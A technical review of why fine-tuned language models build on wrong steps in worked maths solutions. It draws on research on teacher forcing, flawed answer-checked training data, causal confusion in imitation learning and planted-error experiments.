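# Why fine-tuned reasoning models continue from wrong steps instead of recomputing them

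## The failure and the terms needed to describe it

A large language model usually solves a mathematics problem by writing a worked solution, or trace, which is a series of steps from the question to an answer. Developers improve this skill by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, either on example solutions or on its own attempts. Fine-tuning can also give the model an unintended habit of building on a wrong step that is already in the trace, even though the question contains everything needed to redo that step.

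Suppose a shop has 14 boxes of 6 pens and gives away 10 pens. How many are left? The right solution multiplies 14 by 6 to get 84, then subtracts 10 to get 74. Now suppose the model writes 14 × 6 = 82 as its first step. That step is the prefix, the part of the solution already written when the model produces the next step. A prefix that contains an incorrect step, as this one does, is a wrong prefix. Everything the model writes after the prefix is the continuation, which can take four forms.

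| Kind of continuation | What the model writes next | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | "Wait, that is wrong. 14 × 6 = 82." | 72, if it goes on from there |
| Carrying forward | "82 − 10 = 72." | 72 |
| Silent bypass | "After the shop gives away 10 pens, 74 are left." | 74 |
| Correction | "14 × 6 is 84, not 82. So 84 − 10 = 74." | 74 |

The final answer only narrows the model's behavior to two possibilities. An answer of 72 fits both repetition and carrying forward, and 74 fits both silent bypass and correction, so telling them apart requires reading the steps.

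Real completions can be harder to classify. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the opening of a solution to a problem from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, with an arithmetic error planted in it. In one problem, Mark starts with 14 buttons, gets three times as many from a friend and gives away half of the total. The planted step was 42 + 14 = 54 instead of 56. OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28, a clear case of carrying forward. In another problem, the planted step was 40 − 7 = 89. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recomputed the result as 33 and remarked that the partial solution had a typo, which is correction. Mistral Large began by saying it would review the partial solution, also got 33, and never mentioned the 89, which could be called either a correction or a silent bypass.

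The boundary between silent bypass and correction is generally not sharp. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered single steps in solutions by Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, and had a second language model sort the continuations. They then re-sorted the 15,336 continuations that had not carried the error forward, using four wordings of the sorting instruction. The share counted as silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on the wording. Carrying forward is much easier to recognise. Two human annotators agreed on whether the error had propagated in all 500 sampled continuations, and the automatic labels matched their consensus on 96%. Counts of carrying forward are therefore fairly comparable between studies, but the split between bypass and correction depends heavily on how each study sorts the continuations.

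Models that reason in a separate block before answering can carry an error forward in their reasoning and silently bypass it in the final answer, all in one response. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning block. In their leading example, the mistake ran through the reasoning to a wrong conclusion of $20, but the model then gave the right answer, $18.

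### Where the prefix comes from

A model writes a solution one token at a time, a token being a word, a number or a fragment of either. At each point it computes a probability for every possible next token from the question and the prefix, picks one, appends it and starts again. For a question x and a solution with tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the probability of the whole solution is

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

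Once the model has written 82, that number is part of the input to every later prediction, alongside the 14 and the 6. Ordinary generation never deletes a token, so the model can only correct the number by writing more text.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for how lasting errors affect a long solution. Let q be the chance of failing at a step when everything before it is right, and let c measure how much earlier errors add to that chance. If the added risk at each step is c times the sum of all earlier failure chances, the chance of failing at step t is about q(1 + c)^(t−1). When q is 1% and c is 0.1, this chance rises to about 6% by step 20, compared with 1% when c is zero. The formula is only an aid to intuition. Nobody has fitted c to data here, and the approximation breaks down as the probabilities approach one.

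Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) supplies the prefix in a different way. The developer provides a finished example solution, and training raises the probability of each of its tokens given the question and the example's own earlier tokens. With stars marking tokens from the example, training minimises

−Σₜ log p(y*ₜ | x, y*₁, …, y*ₜ₋₁).

During training, the prefix always comes from the example, not from the model's own output. Researchers call this teacher forcing. In the pen problem, a model in training may put most of its probability on 82 at the end of the first step. The loss penalises this and the update shifts some probability towards 84, but the prefix for the next prediction contains 84 either way. The model therefore practises subtracting 10 from 84 but never practises dealing with an 82 that it produced itself.

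This mismatch between training and use is usually called exposure bias, which *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) credits to two 2015 papers, one by Bengio and colleagues and one by Ranzato and colleagues. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) concludes from this mismatch that the model never learns to recover from failure, because SFT treats all the earlier steps in an example as correct. The argument looks right for examples that contain no mistakes, but "never" seems too strong in general, since an example solution can include a mistake and its repair.

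Teacher forcing also means that once "84 − 10 =" is in the prefix, a model can predict 74 without using the question. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025), summarising work by Bachmann and Nagarajan from 2024, describes the general pattern, in which the prefix reveals part of the answer, the model learns to predict the easy tokens from it, and the difficult early decision gets too little training signal.

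Three other training methods come up constantly in this literature, and they differ in who writes the solutions and in what the developer checks.

Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) is SFT on solutions that the model sampled itself, keeping only those with a correct final answer. For instance, in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) sampled 100 solutions per question and kept at most four correct and varied ones. Since the check covers only the final answer, a solution that contains 14 × 6 = 82 but still reaches the correct answer, 74, goes into the training set. The 82 is a spurious step, which is an incorrect or irrelevant step in a solution whose final answer is correct. Setlur and colleagues link such steps to causal confusion, a known problem in imitation learning.

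Distillation is SFT of a student model on solutions written by a teacher model. The student can pick up the teacher's way of working along with its answers. Many of these experiments use DeepSeek's R1 distills, a family of open models trained on about 600,000 traces. Tsui (2025) points out in *Self-Correction Bench* that those traces include errors followed by corrections.

In reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, the model writes complete attempts and is rewarded for those whose final answer a checker accepts. The prefix is the model's own text, including any mistakes. In the simplest version, an attempt with a corrected mistake gets the same reward as one without mistakes. But the reward applies to the whole attempt and does not identify the step that corrected the mistake.

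von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, reserve the term "reasoning model" for models that learned to write long traces through this kind of RL, or through distillation from a model that did. The distinction is useful, because reasoning models and ordinary instruction-tuned models behave quite differently after a wrong step.

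### Useful and spurious dependence

Later steps should normally use earlier ones. A model that multiplied 14 by 6 again at every line would waste computation and could not make progress on a long problem. So a continuation's dependence on the prefix is not by itself a sign of a fault.

The individual step does not reveal one either. In the pen example, 82 − 10 = 72 is correct arithmetic. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) encountered this problem when labelling steps as right or wrong. A later step can be a valid calculation on an earlier wrong number, and it is unclear whether to judge it by itself or by its contribution to the answer. The paper's solution was to cut off every trace after its first mistake, which works for building a dataset but removes the part of the trace that this report is about.

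Useful and spurious dependence differ when the prefix and the question disagree. Dependence is useful when the model relies on 84 because 84 is the number of pens in the boxes. It is spurious when the model learned it from what tends to appear together in training solutions, and when it persists even though the model could check the step against the question. If the question gives no way to check a wrong figure, such as a price copied from a list the model cannot see, it is not odd for the model to carry that figure forward.

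A single wrong answer doesn't establish either half of the definition. A model may answer 72 because it cannot multiply 14 by 6, in which case better arithmetic would fix the problem. Tsui's experiments provide evidence against this as a general explanation. Tsui placed the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply, and 14 open models without reasoning training often corrected it only in the user's message. A model may also continue from 82 because the prompt asked it to complete a given solution. Aravindan and Kejriwal themselves suggest that some models prioritize following the instruction over addressing the contradiction. Even when a model clearly could have checked the step and did not, its output alone cannot show that training solutions taught it the habit. Showing that requires changing the training data and comparing the resulting models.

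It would also be a mistake to aim for as little dependence on earlier steps as possible. On GSM8K, Gemma-2-9B carried Jia and Mu's altered steps forward only 3.9% of the time, mostly reaching the right answer as if the alteration were not there. But a reader can then learn little from the written steps about how the model got its answer, which makes it harder to supervise the model by reading them. Too much doubt can also lower accuracy. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, inserted a tag reading 10% confidence after correct steps. The four models tested then abandoned some of their valid reasoning, and the share of problems solved fell by as much as 22.8 percentage points. A remedy therefore has to make models drop wrong steps while still keeping the right ones.

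### Which models the evidence covers

Most of the direct evidence comes from open models of roughly 0.4 to 72 billion parameters working on mathematics, code and toy tasks, largely because access to closed models is limited. The basic test puts a wrong prefix into the model's reply and lets the model continue, which Tsui notes most closed models do not allow. Requests with a pre-written start to the reply return an error on both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *migration guide* for the latter. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* says that those two models never return their raw reasoning, so outsiders cannot plant a step in it or read what follows.

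Strong models often do well where researchers have found a workaround. In Aravindan and Kejriwal's completion task, a planted arithmetic error lowered the accuracy of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters by 29 to 58 points. It lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 7 points and had no effect on that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. The task had only 100 problems, all easy for these models, so gaps of a few points mean little, but the contrast with the small models is too large to be chance. Gemini's remark about a typo in "the partial solution" suggests that it treated the text as someone else's work, and Tsui's results suggest that this makes correction easier.

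Reasoning training seems to help open models recover from wrong steps. Von Recum and colleagues inserted wrong steps into the traces of reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on problems the models could already solve, and the models mostly recovered. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes correction after an overt error, such as a failed check, from correction that begins with doubt alone. The second kind was largely absent from ordinary language models but appeared consistently in reasoning models. Yet *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that open reasoning models lost substantial accuracy when their first step was slightly altered. So reasoning models still depend on wrong steps in some cases, and the question is when and why.

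Planted errors may also make models look better at correcting mistakes than they are. A mistake a model makes itself while generating freely, called an on-policy error, tends to occur on problems the model finds hard. Phan and colleagues found that when a model's reasoning reached a wrong conclusion without their intervention, the final answer was nearly always wrong too, although their count leaves out mistakes the model repaired earlier in its reasoning. Theron asked four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters to state their confidence after every step. Their average stated confidence at the first wrong step was still between 95% and 99.9%.

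## How flawed solutions teach a model to follow the written step

### Wrong steps that pass an answer check

Developers rarely have anyone read the worked solutions they train on. They usually check just the final answer, so any solution that reaches the right answer through wrong steps passes.

*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal et al., 2025) gives an example in which a student must choose a program of four courses from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin, including English and at least one mathematics course. A Gemma model with 27 billion parameters split the problem into three cases. It correctly counted three programs in the first case, which includes both mathematics courses. It described the second as Algebra plus another mathematics course and the third as Geometry plus another mathematics course. Both repeat the first case, but the model counted three programs in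 each, for a total of 9. The right answer is also 9, because the cases it should have counted (Algebra without Geometry, and Geometry without Algebra) happen to contain three programs each.

Chandra and colleagues read ten solutions with correct answers from this Gemma model and ten from one of Alibaba's open Qwen models. They judged four of the Gemma solutions and two of the Qwen solutions fundamentally flawed. Twenty solutions are far too few to establish a rate, but a larger dataset shows a similar pattern. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), mathematicians with doctoral-level training marked the first wrong step in solutions by twelve open models.

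| Source of the problems | Answer-correct solutions | Share with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competitions) | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiads) | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 500 | 51.8% |

The rate rose with difficulty for every model, and no model was much worse than the others. The rate includes some solutions that contain no false statement, because the annotators counted a missing condition or justification as an error. But it leaves out the roughly 30% of all solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded because too few annotators agreed. Annotators agreed less often about solutions with errors, where they had to choose the same step, so the discards probably removed more flawed solutions than sound ones.

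Hard problems also fill a training set with flawed solutions for a purely statistical reason, which *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) sets out. Let α be the chance that a sampled solution is truly correct, and ε the chance that the checker accepts one that is not. The flawed share of the accepted solutions is then

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε).

Suppose ε = 5%. If the model truly solves a problem half the time, about 5% of the accepted solutions are flawed. If it truly solves the problem only 1% of the time, about 83% are flawed. Rejection fine-tuning is prone to this problem because developers sample many times to get an accepted solution to a hard question.

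Other studies give quite different rates, mostly because they define a flaw differently. In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students checked solutions by two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The models answered 117 of 146 competition problems correctly, and the students found the reasoning sound in 49.6% of those cases. For problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, they found it sound in none of 13. They applied a strict standard, failing solutions that guessed a general rule from a few examples. Guo and colleagues also write that 57.7% of sampled solutions from OpenMathReasoning, an NVIDIA training set, are flawed, but their table gives 57.7% as the share of answer-correct solutions with sound reasoning, which would make the flawed share 42.3%.

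At the low end, *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) reports that 66 of 996 solutions with correct answers (6.6%) scored poorly on reasoning. The score mainly reflects how many of a reference solution's steps appear in the model's solution, so it can miss a single wrong step in an otherwise complete solution.

Stronger models also reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested leading models of that year on 32 questions that a baseline model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning. GPT-5's reasoning was flawed in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and that of o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, in 12 of 25. These are not general rates, because the questions were deliberately unrepresentative.

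The problem also persists when a model trains on its own attempts. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge solutions by three open models, and found flaws in 20% to 40% of those that reached the correct answer. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers that came from flawed solutions stayed at around 30%. A model's verdicts are weaker evidence than a mathematician's, and Ding and colleagues found that many judge models flag trivial issues such as unsimplified fractions. Still, the 20% to 40% range fits the human labels for problems of similar difficulty.

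So the share of flawed solutions in an answer-checked training set may range from a few percent for easy problems to about half for olympiad problems. Such a set can still be useful. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), models trained only on solutions with wrong answers improved nearly as much as models trained only on solutions with right answers. What a model learns from a wrong step depends on what comes after that step.

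### What the loss does with a wrong step

The SFT loss from the previous section adds up over tokens. If we group the tokens into steps s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, the loss for one example becomes

−Σₖ log p(sₖ | x, s₁, …, sₖ₋₁).

Suppose an example solution to the pen problem starts with 14 × 6 = 82. Two terms of the sum then matter:

−log p("14 × 6 = 82" | question) − log p(next step | question, "14 × 6 = 82").

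The first term makes the model more likely to write the mistake itself. The second trains it to produce whatever follows the mistake in the example. Nothing in the formula distinguishes 82 from 84, so the effect of the second term depends on the example's next step. Training makes carrying forward more likely if that step is "82 − 10 = 72", silent bypass more likely if it is "74 are left", and correction more likely if it is "14 × 6 is 84, not 82".

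Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, created this contrast in artificial data. They wrote a program that records its calculations as a trace, then corrupted the traces in two ways. For static noise, they changed digits or deleted lines after the program had finished, so the later steps dropped the error and still used the right values. For dynamic noise, they changed a value while the program was running, so everything after it used the wrong value and carried the error forward. Fine-tuned models tolerated far more static noise than dynamic noise.

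Havrilla and Iyer suggest that a model can learn from a trace with a dropped error because it can draw on several earlier steps at once. In their example, the third line of a linear equation's solution is wrong, but the first two lines still imply the correct fourth line and can outweigh the third. When an error is carried forward, all the later steps agree with it, and only the question and the steps before the error conflict with it.

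An answer check changes the mix of the two kinds, so we should expect fewer carried-forward errors in checked data than in unchecked data. An error carried to the end usually produces a wrong answer, such as 72 pens, and the check removes that solution. A flawed solution passes if a later step drops the error, a second error cancels it, or the flawed step happened to give the right number, as in the course problem. But plenty of training data is unchecked. For their first round of SFT, Setlur and colleagues assumed that the solutions from GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were accurate and filtered out only duplicates, badly formatted answers and obvious failures.

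Errors that a solution drops before reaching its answer can teach a different bad habit. Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* that distillation usually treats the reasoning as reliable whenever the answer is right. If the written steps don't support the answer, a student model can learn to predict the answer straight from the question, and its steps and answer may then disagree. This is close to the opposite of following a wrong step, and the same flawed dataset could encourage both.

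### When following the written step pays

A small calculation with made-up numbers shows how the two kinds of error have opposing effects. The calculation does not come from any of the papers.

Suppose every step in the training solutions uses the result of the previous step, and a share e of the written results are wrong. After a wrong result, the next step carries it forward in a share r of cases and otherwise uses the right value. We can compare two rules for predicting the next step. One uses the written result as it stands. The other recomputes the result from the question, which succeeds with probability a. We leave out cases in which a wrong value matches by luck.

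Following the written result fails only when that result is wrong and the example drops it. This happens at a rate of

e(1 − r).

Recomputing can fail in two ways. In a share er of all cases the example carries a wrong result forward, and recomputing always mispredicts it. In the other 1 − er, the example uses the right value, and recomputing fails only if the model makes a mistake of its own. The total is

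(1 − a)(1 − er) + er.

With 5% of results wrong (e = 0.05) and recomputation 98% accurate (a = 0.98), the rates are as follows.

| Share of wrong results carried forward (r) | Following mispredicts | Recomputing mispredicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00% | 2.00% |
| 0.3 | 3.50% | 3.47% |
| 0.5 | 2.50% | 4.45% |
| 1 | 0% | 6.90% |

Recomputing does better than following the written step if the examples drop every error, and worse if they carry half of the errors forward. The two do equally well when the share of errors carried forward is r = (e − (1 − a)) / (e(1 + a)), or about 0.30 for these numbers.

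By the formula, recomputing can do better than following only if e is larger than 1 − a, which means that the training solutions must contain more errors than the model would make by recomputing. If the solutions are perfect, following never fails, and recomputing can at best match it. Correct steps are therefore enough to favour following, and carried-forward errors favour it further, so dropped errors are the only part of this data that favours recomputing.

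The labels from Zheng and colleagues allow a rough check of whether an error rate of 5% is realistic. If each flawed solution contains exactly one wrong step, the share of flawed solutions and the typical solution length imply that, among solutions with correct final answers, about 0.7% of steps are wrong in GSM8K, 3% in MATH and 6% or 7% in Omni-MATH. The true rates could be higher, because the annotators stopped at the first error. For the same reason, the labels can't be used to estimate r, the number that matters most in this calculation.

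The toy leaves out a lot. A real model does not have to pick one rule; it could follow the results of long calculations and recompute short ones, or give some weight to both. The loss also scores probabilities, not single guesses. If a model is certain that a written result is wrong, but nothing else in the prefix or the question shows what the example will do next, the loss is lowest when the model gives probability r to the step that carries the error forward and 1 − r to the step that drops it. A model with perfect arithmetic could therefore still learn to carry errors forward because the examples do.

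The calculation also leaves out how hard each rule is to learn. Copying a number is much simpler than multiplying two numbers, so a model may well learn to copy first. Once copying predicts nearly every step, little error remains to train the model to recompute.

### Causal confusion

Setlur and colleagues explain the harm from spurious steps differently, and their explanation applies even when later steps in the example don't use the error. They kept the number of questions fixed at 8,000 or 16,000 and increased the number of training solutions from 10,000 to 50,000, using a model's own solutions that reached the correct answer. More solutions helped at first, but then the gains stopped, and on GSM8K the test error rose again.

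They blame the spurious steps in those solutions. Let yₖ be such a step and yₖ₊₁ the valid step that follows it. Training raises p(yₖ₊₁ | x, y₁, …, yₖ), and the model can learn to treat yₖ as a reason for yₖ₊₁. In the pen example, a model trained on many solutions that have a miscalculated product just before the right answer might learn to use that product as a cue for the answer. On a new problem, it may write a similar wrong step, but the continuation it learned may not fit.

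In the toy calculation, solutions that drop an error favour recomputing. Setlur and colleagues are in effect saying that the model may fit such solutions another way, neither recomputing nor carrying the error forward but memorising which wrong steps go with which valid ones. That seems plausible for a large model that sees the same questions many times. They tested the idea by adding more spurious steps to the training solutions, but they mainly measured how many problems the model then solved. That number fell, which shows that the added steps did harm but not that later steps had come to depend on them.

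The idea comes from research on imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with a network that learns to drive from camera images. The images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking very well by watching the light, since the light is on in nearly every frame in which the driver is braking. This doesn't help the network decide when to brake on the road, because the light only comes on after the network has braked. A network that cannot see the dashboard has to learn from what is in the road, and it drives better despite having less information.

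de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in standard control tasks, including a car climbing a hill, a hopping robot and the video game Pong. One set of networks saw the expert's previous action along with the normal input. The other set saw either random noise in its place or the unaltered game image. Both kinds reached nearly zero error on expert demonstrations that they had not trained on. When they had to act for themselves, the networks that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or failed altogether. In Pong they predicted the expert better than the other networks and still scored worse.

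They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues with a simulated car in the game Grand Theft Auto V.

| Input to the driving network | Prediction error on held-out data (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the car's past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without them | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

Giving the network information about the past improved its predictions of the expert's behavior but made its driving much worse. A developer who looked only at prediction error would have chosen the wrong network. The same could happen in SFT, where held-out loss is also measured on prefixes the model didn't write.

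Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, narrowed the idea to a common special case they call the copycat problem. In their example, an expert driver waiting at a red light brakes until it turns green, then accelerates. A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong only at the moment the light changes, so its training error is tiny, but it never drives off. Wen and colleagues expect this failure when successive expert actions are strongly correlated and the learner can also recover past actions from its input.

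They looked for it in six simulated robot tasks. For each task, they trained a small network to predict the next action from the previous nine, first on the expert's actions and then on those of a policy that had learned from the expert. The learned policy was more predictable in all six. In the Hopper task, the squared prediction error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the learned policy. The more a policy's predictability exceeded its expert's, the worse the policy tended to perform. Some learned policies for a running robot never started to move.

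Both conditions hold for worked solutions, the second trivially, because the prefix is part of the input. But the analogy is limited, because a brake light never causes braking, whereas an intermediate result in a correct solution is the reason for the next step. A copied result correlates with the next step without causing it only when the person or model that produced the example wrote one value and continued from another. Wen and colleagues faced a similar problem. Their method removes information about the previous action from the network's internal representation, but removing all of it would have made the next action hard to predict, so they remove only the information that the previous action does not share with the next one.

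According to de Haan and colleagues, switching the light on and off and watching the expert shows whether the light causes the expert to brake. Recordings alone generally cannot show this, because the light and the braking always occur together in them. The equivalent test for a language model is to replace 84 with 82 in the prefix and read what the model writes next.

### A shortcut learned from correct solutions

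A toy task shows how far a model can go in following the written step when its training data contains no errors. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) had models find paths in star-shaped graphs, where several arms lead out from a central node. The question lists all the connections in random order and names the center and a goal at the end of one arm. The answer is the sequence of nodes from the center to the goal.

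In a graph with the center 4 and the arms 4–8–2–7, 4–9–1–3 and 4–5–10–6, the right answer for the goal 7 is 4, 8, 2, 7. The difficult part is choosing 8, because the model has to work out which arm ends at 7. Once 8 is in the prefix, the model can look up the remaining nodes without considering the goal, because 8 has only one outward connection, to 2, and 2 has only one, to 7.

Under teacher forcing, this lookup predicts every later node perfectly. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. They argue that once a model has learned the cheat, only the first node still requires finding the right arm, and that a single token is too weak a signal to teach the model how to find it.

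The researchers trained two transformers and a model with a different architecture, Mamba, on 200,000 graphs until the models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the right path about as often as they would by chance, which is half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five. The researchers then put a random neighbour of the center, such as 9 in the example, into the prefix as the first node. In nearly 100% of cases, the models followed that arm to its end, continuing from 9 to 1 and 3, even when it did not lead to the goal. The exception was graphs with many arms, which were hard to learn.

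This is a very pure case of carrying forward. The models were trained on solutions with no wrong steps, and they followed the wrong first node even though the question contained everything needed to see that it was wrong. This agrees with the toy calculation, in which perfect solutions never penalise following the written step.

Two changes to the training support their account of the cause. When the answers listed the path backwards from the goal, each node followed from the one before without any planning, and even models trained from scratch solved the task. In the second change, the models were given meaningless placeholder tokens instead of the correct earlier nodes and had to predict the whole path at once. Most models could not learn from this at all, but on some of the easier graphs, models learned the task, including how to predict the first node.

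In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) accepts the result but doubts that teacher forcing fully explains it. Frydenlund, whose example graph appears above, first trained small models to predict only the first node. This left nothing to cheat on, but the models still failed. Bachmann and Nagarajan can answer that the later nodes were supposed to provide the missing training signal, and that removing them doesn't restore it. But Frydenlund also showed that the layout of the question matters a great deal. When each arm's connections stayed together and the goal came before the graph, models trained with ordinary teacher forcing learned the task in all 11 runs, with two to five arms. When the connections were shuffled, the models failed even if the goal came first.

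So the models' failure to learn the first node comes partly from the way the question presents the graph. Frydenlund's experiments don't challenge the other finding, that models followed whatever node they were given. But we should be cautious about applying that finding to mathematics, for two reasons. First, a model that has never learned to choose the right arm cannot notice that it is on the wrong one, whereas many models that carry 82 forward can multiply 14 by 6. Second, the answer format doesn't allow corrections. From node 9, the only continuation that follows the graph's connections is the rest of the wrong arm.

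### Distribution shift, the rival explanation

The older explanation for these failures doesn't depend on wrong links or shortcuts. A program that learns from an expert sees only the situations the expert gets into. When it acts on its own, it makes a small mistake and ends up in a situation the expert never met, where it has no example to follow. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong, which takes it further from anything it has seen. Researchers call the move to unfamiliar situations distribution shift, and the growing chain of mistakes compounding error.

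Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed the best-known remedy, an algorithm called DAgger. The learner acts on its own, an expert gives the correct action for each situation the learner reached, and these corrections are added to the training data for the next round. The method did better than earlier approaches in a racing game, Super Mario Bros. and handwriting recognition. The equivalent for a language model would be to let it write its own prefixes, mistakes included, and have a teacher supply the right next step.

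The exposure-bias argument also applies to worked solutions. Training only on correct prefixes doesn't determine what the model does after a wrong one. If copying the written step worked on every training example, the model will probably copy a wrong step too. Distribution shift explains why training doesn't discourage this behavior, while the star-graph shortcut explains why the model learns it.

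Bachmann and Nagarajan give the standard formula for compounding error. If a model makes a mistake at each token with probability ε, given a correct prefix, the chance of a completely correct answer with L tokens is about

(1 − ε)ᴸ.

With ε at 1% and 200 tokens, the chance of at least one mistake is roughly 86%. The formula is often a poor guide to worked solutions because it assumes that only one exact wording is right and that no mistake can be repaired. Bachmann and Nagarajan also stress that it describes a different failure from theirs. A model with compounding errors may have learned to predict each next step almost perfectly, and a program that checks its work and backtracks could correct its mistakes. The star-graph models never learned to predict the first node, so such a program would have no good prediction to work with. *Looking beyond the next token* likewise lists the cascade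 of errors as a separate problem that follows once the model has failed to learn the early decision.

Distribution shift and causal confusion can act together. A false link to the brake light does damage only when the situation changes, because the link always holds while the expert is driving. De Haan and colleagues argue that many failures attributed to distribution shift are really due to this kind of causal confusion. Still, the two explanations lead to different expectations about training data.

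| Observation | Expected if flawed solutions taught false links | Expected under distribution shift alone |
|---|---|---|
| Remove every wrong step from the training solutions | The model follows wrong steps less often | It follows them as often or more often |
| Test with errors unlike any in the training data | It copes better than with familiar errors | It copes worse |
| Replace a familiar spurious step in the prefix with a correct one | Accuracy may fall, because the cue is gone | Accuracy rises |
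| Add more of the model's own answer-correct solutions | Accuracy eventually falls as spurious steps accumulate | Accuracy rises, because the prefixes resemble the model's own |

The evidence is mixed. The star-graph models trained on perfect data and still followed wrong nodes almost every time, which suggests that models can follow wrong steps without learning false links from flawed solutions. Results from Setlur and colleagues suggest that false links do contribute. They trained a model on extra solutions from a very similar model, which should have made its own prefixes more familiar, yet its accuracy on GSM8K stalled and then fell. Distribution shift alone does not predict this, but ordinary overfitting might, since they kept adding solutions to the same questions.

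Training on errors followed by corrections would not separate the two explanations, because an improvement would fit either one. Such examples show the model what to do after a wrong step, as DAgger would, but they also break the link between the wrong step and the one after it. A better experiment would build several training sets from the same wrong steps, with the next step carrying the error forward, dropping it or correcting it. If only familiarity with wrong prefixes mattered, even the set that carries the error forward should help. If the link to the next step matters, that set should make the model follow wrong steps more often than training on clean solutions does.

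## Training experiments with errors planted in the solutions

Researchers have run parts of such an experiment. They fine-tuned a model on solutions with planted errors and compared it with a model trained on cleaner solutions, usually by counting how many test problems each solved. This count shows whether the errors lowered accuracy, but it is only indirect evidence that the model learned to rely on wrong steps.

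### Wrong steps inserted into correct solutions

Setlur and colleagues came closest to testing the causal-confusion idea directly. They used GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro to write new problems and solutions modelled on GSM8K and MATH, then fine-tuned the base model DeepSeek-Math-7B on them. The resulting SFT model wrote its own solutions to the same problems, and for RFT the researchers trained a fresh copy of the base model on the correct ones.

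This rejection fine-tuning (RFT) worked well at first. Even with one solution per problem in each dataset, the model trained on self-written solutions beat the SFT model by more than one percentage point. With several solutions per problem, RFT helped about as much as doubling the number of problems. Setlur and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the base model having less to memorise, because it already gave the self-written solutions a higher probability than those from GPT-4 and Gemini.

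Adding more solutions to the same problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it partly reversed the earlier gains. Adding new problems along with their solutions had no such limit in the experiments. With new problems, the error fell roughly in proportion to D^(−0.15) on GSM8K and D^(−0.05) on MATH, where D is the number of examples, so doubling the data cut the error by about 10% on GSM8K and 3% on MATH.

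To test whether spurious steps were the cause, the researchers planted more of them. They took solutions in which the SFT model had reached a wrong answer, cut them off after different steps, and had the model complete each one several times. If most completions from a step failed, they counted that step as spurious. They then inserted such steps at random points in the correct solutions and left the rest unchanged, so every solution still ended in the right answer.

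In one of the resulting training examples, a boy called Carl takes 12 marbles out of a jar and loses half of them. He takes out 10 more, and his mother brings him another 25. The question is how many he will put in the jar afterwards. The solution correctly gives 6 marbles after the loss and 16 after he takes out 10 more. It then wrongly adds 12 to the 16 and states that 28 marbles "are left". But the next step adds 25 to the 16, not the 28, and reaches the right answer, 41.

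A model trained on such solutions did worse than the SFT model. Ordinary RFT does better than SFT, so the planted steps more than cancelled RFT's benefit. Setlur and colleagues also read some of the model's output and found that it often wrote more incorrect steps of this kind.

The result is clear evidence that spurious steps can do harm even when a solution recovers from them, but weaker evidence about how. In Carl's problem the solution drops the 28, and in the toy calculation an error that the example drops favours recomputing over following. Causal confusion could still explain the damage if the model memorised which planted step goes with which continuation. A simpler possibility is that the model writes the planted steps more often, since training also raises their probability. The researchers had picked steps from which the SFT model rarely recovered, so a model that writes more of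 them will fail more often even if it deals with them the same way as before.

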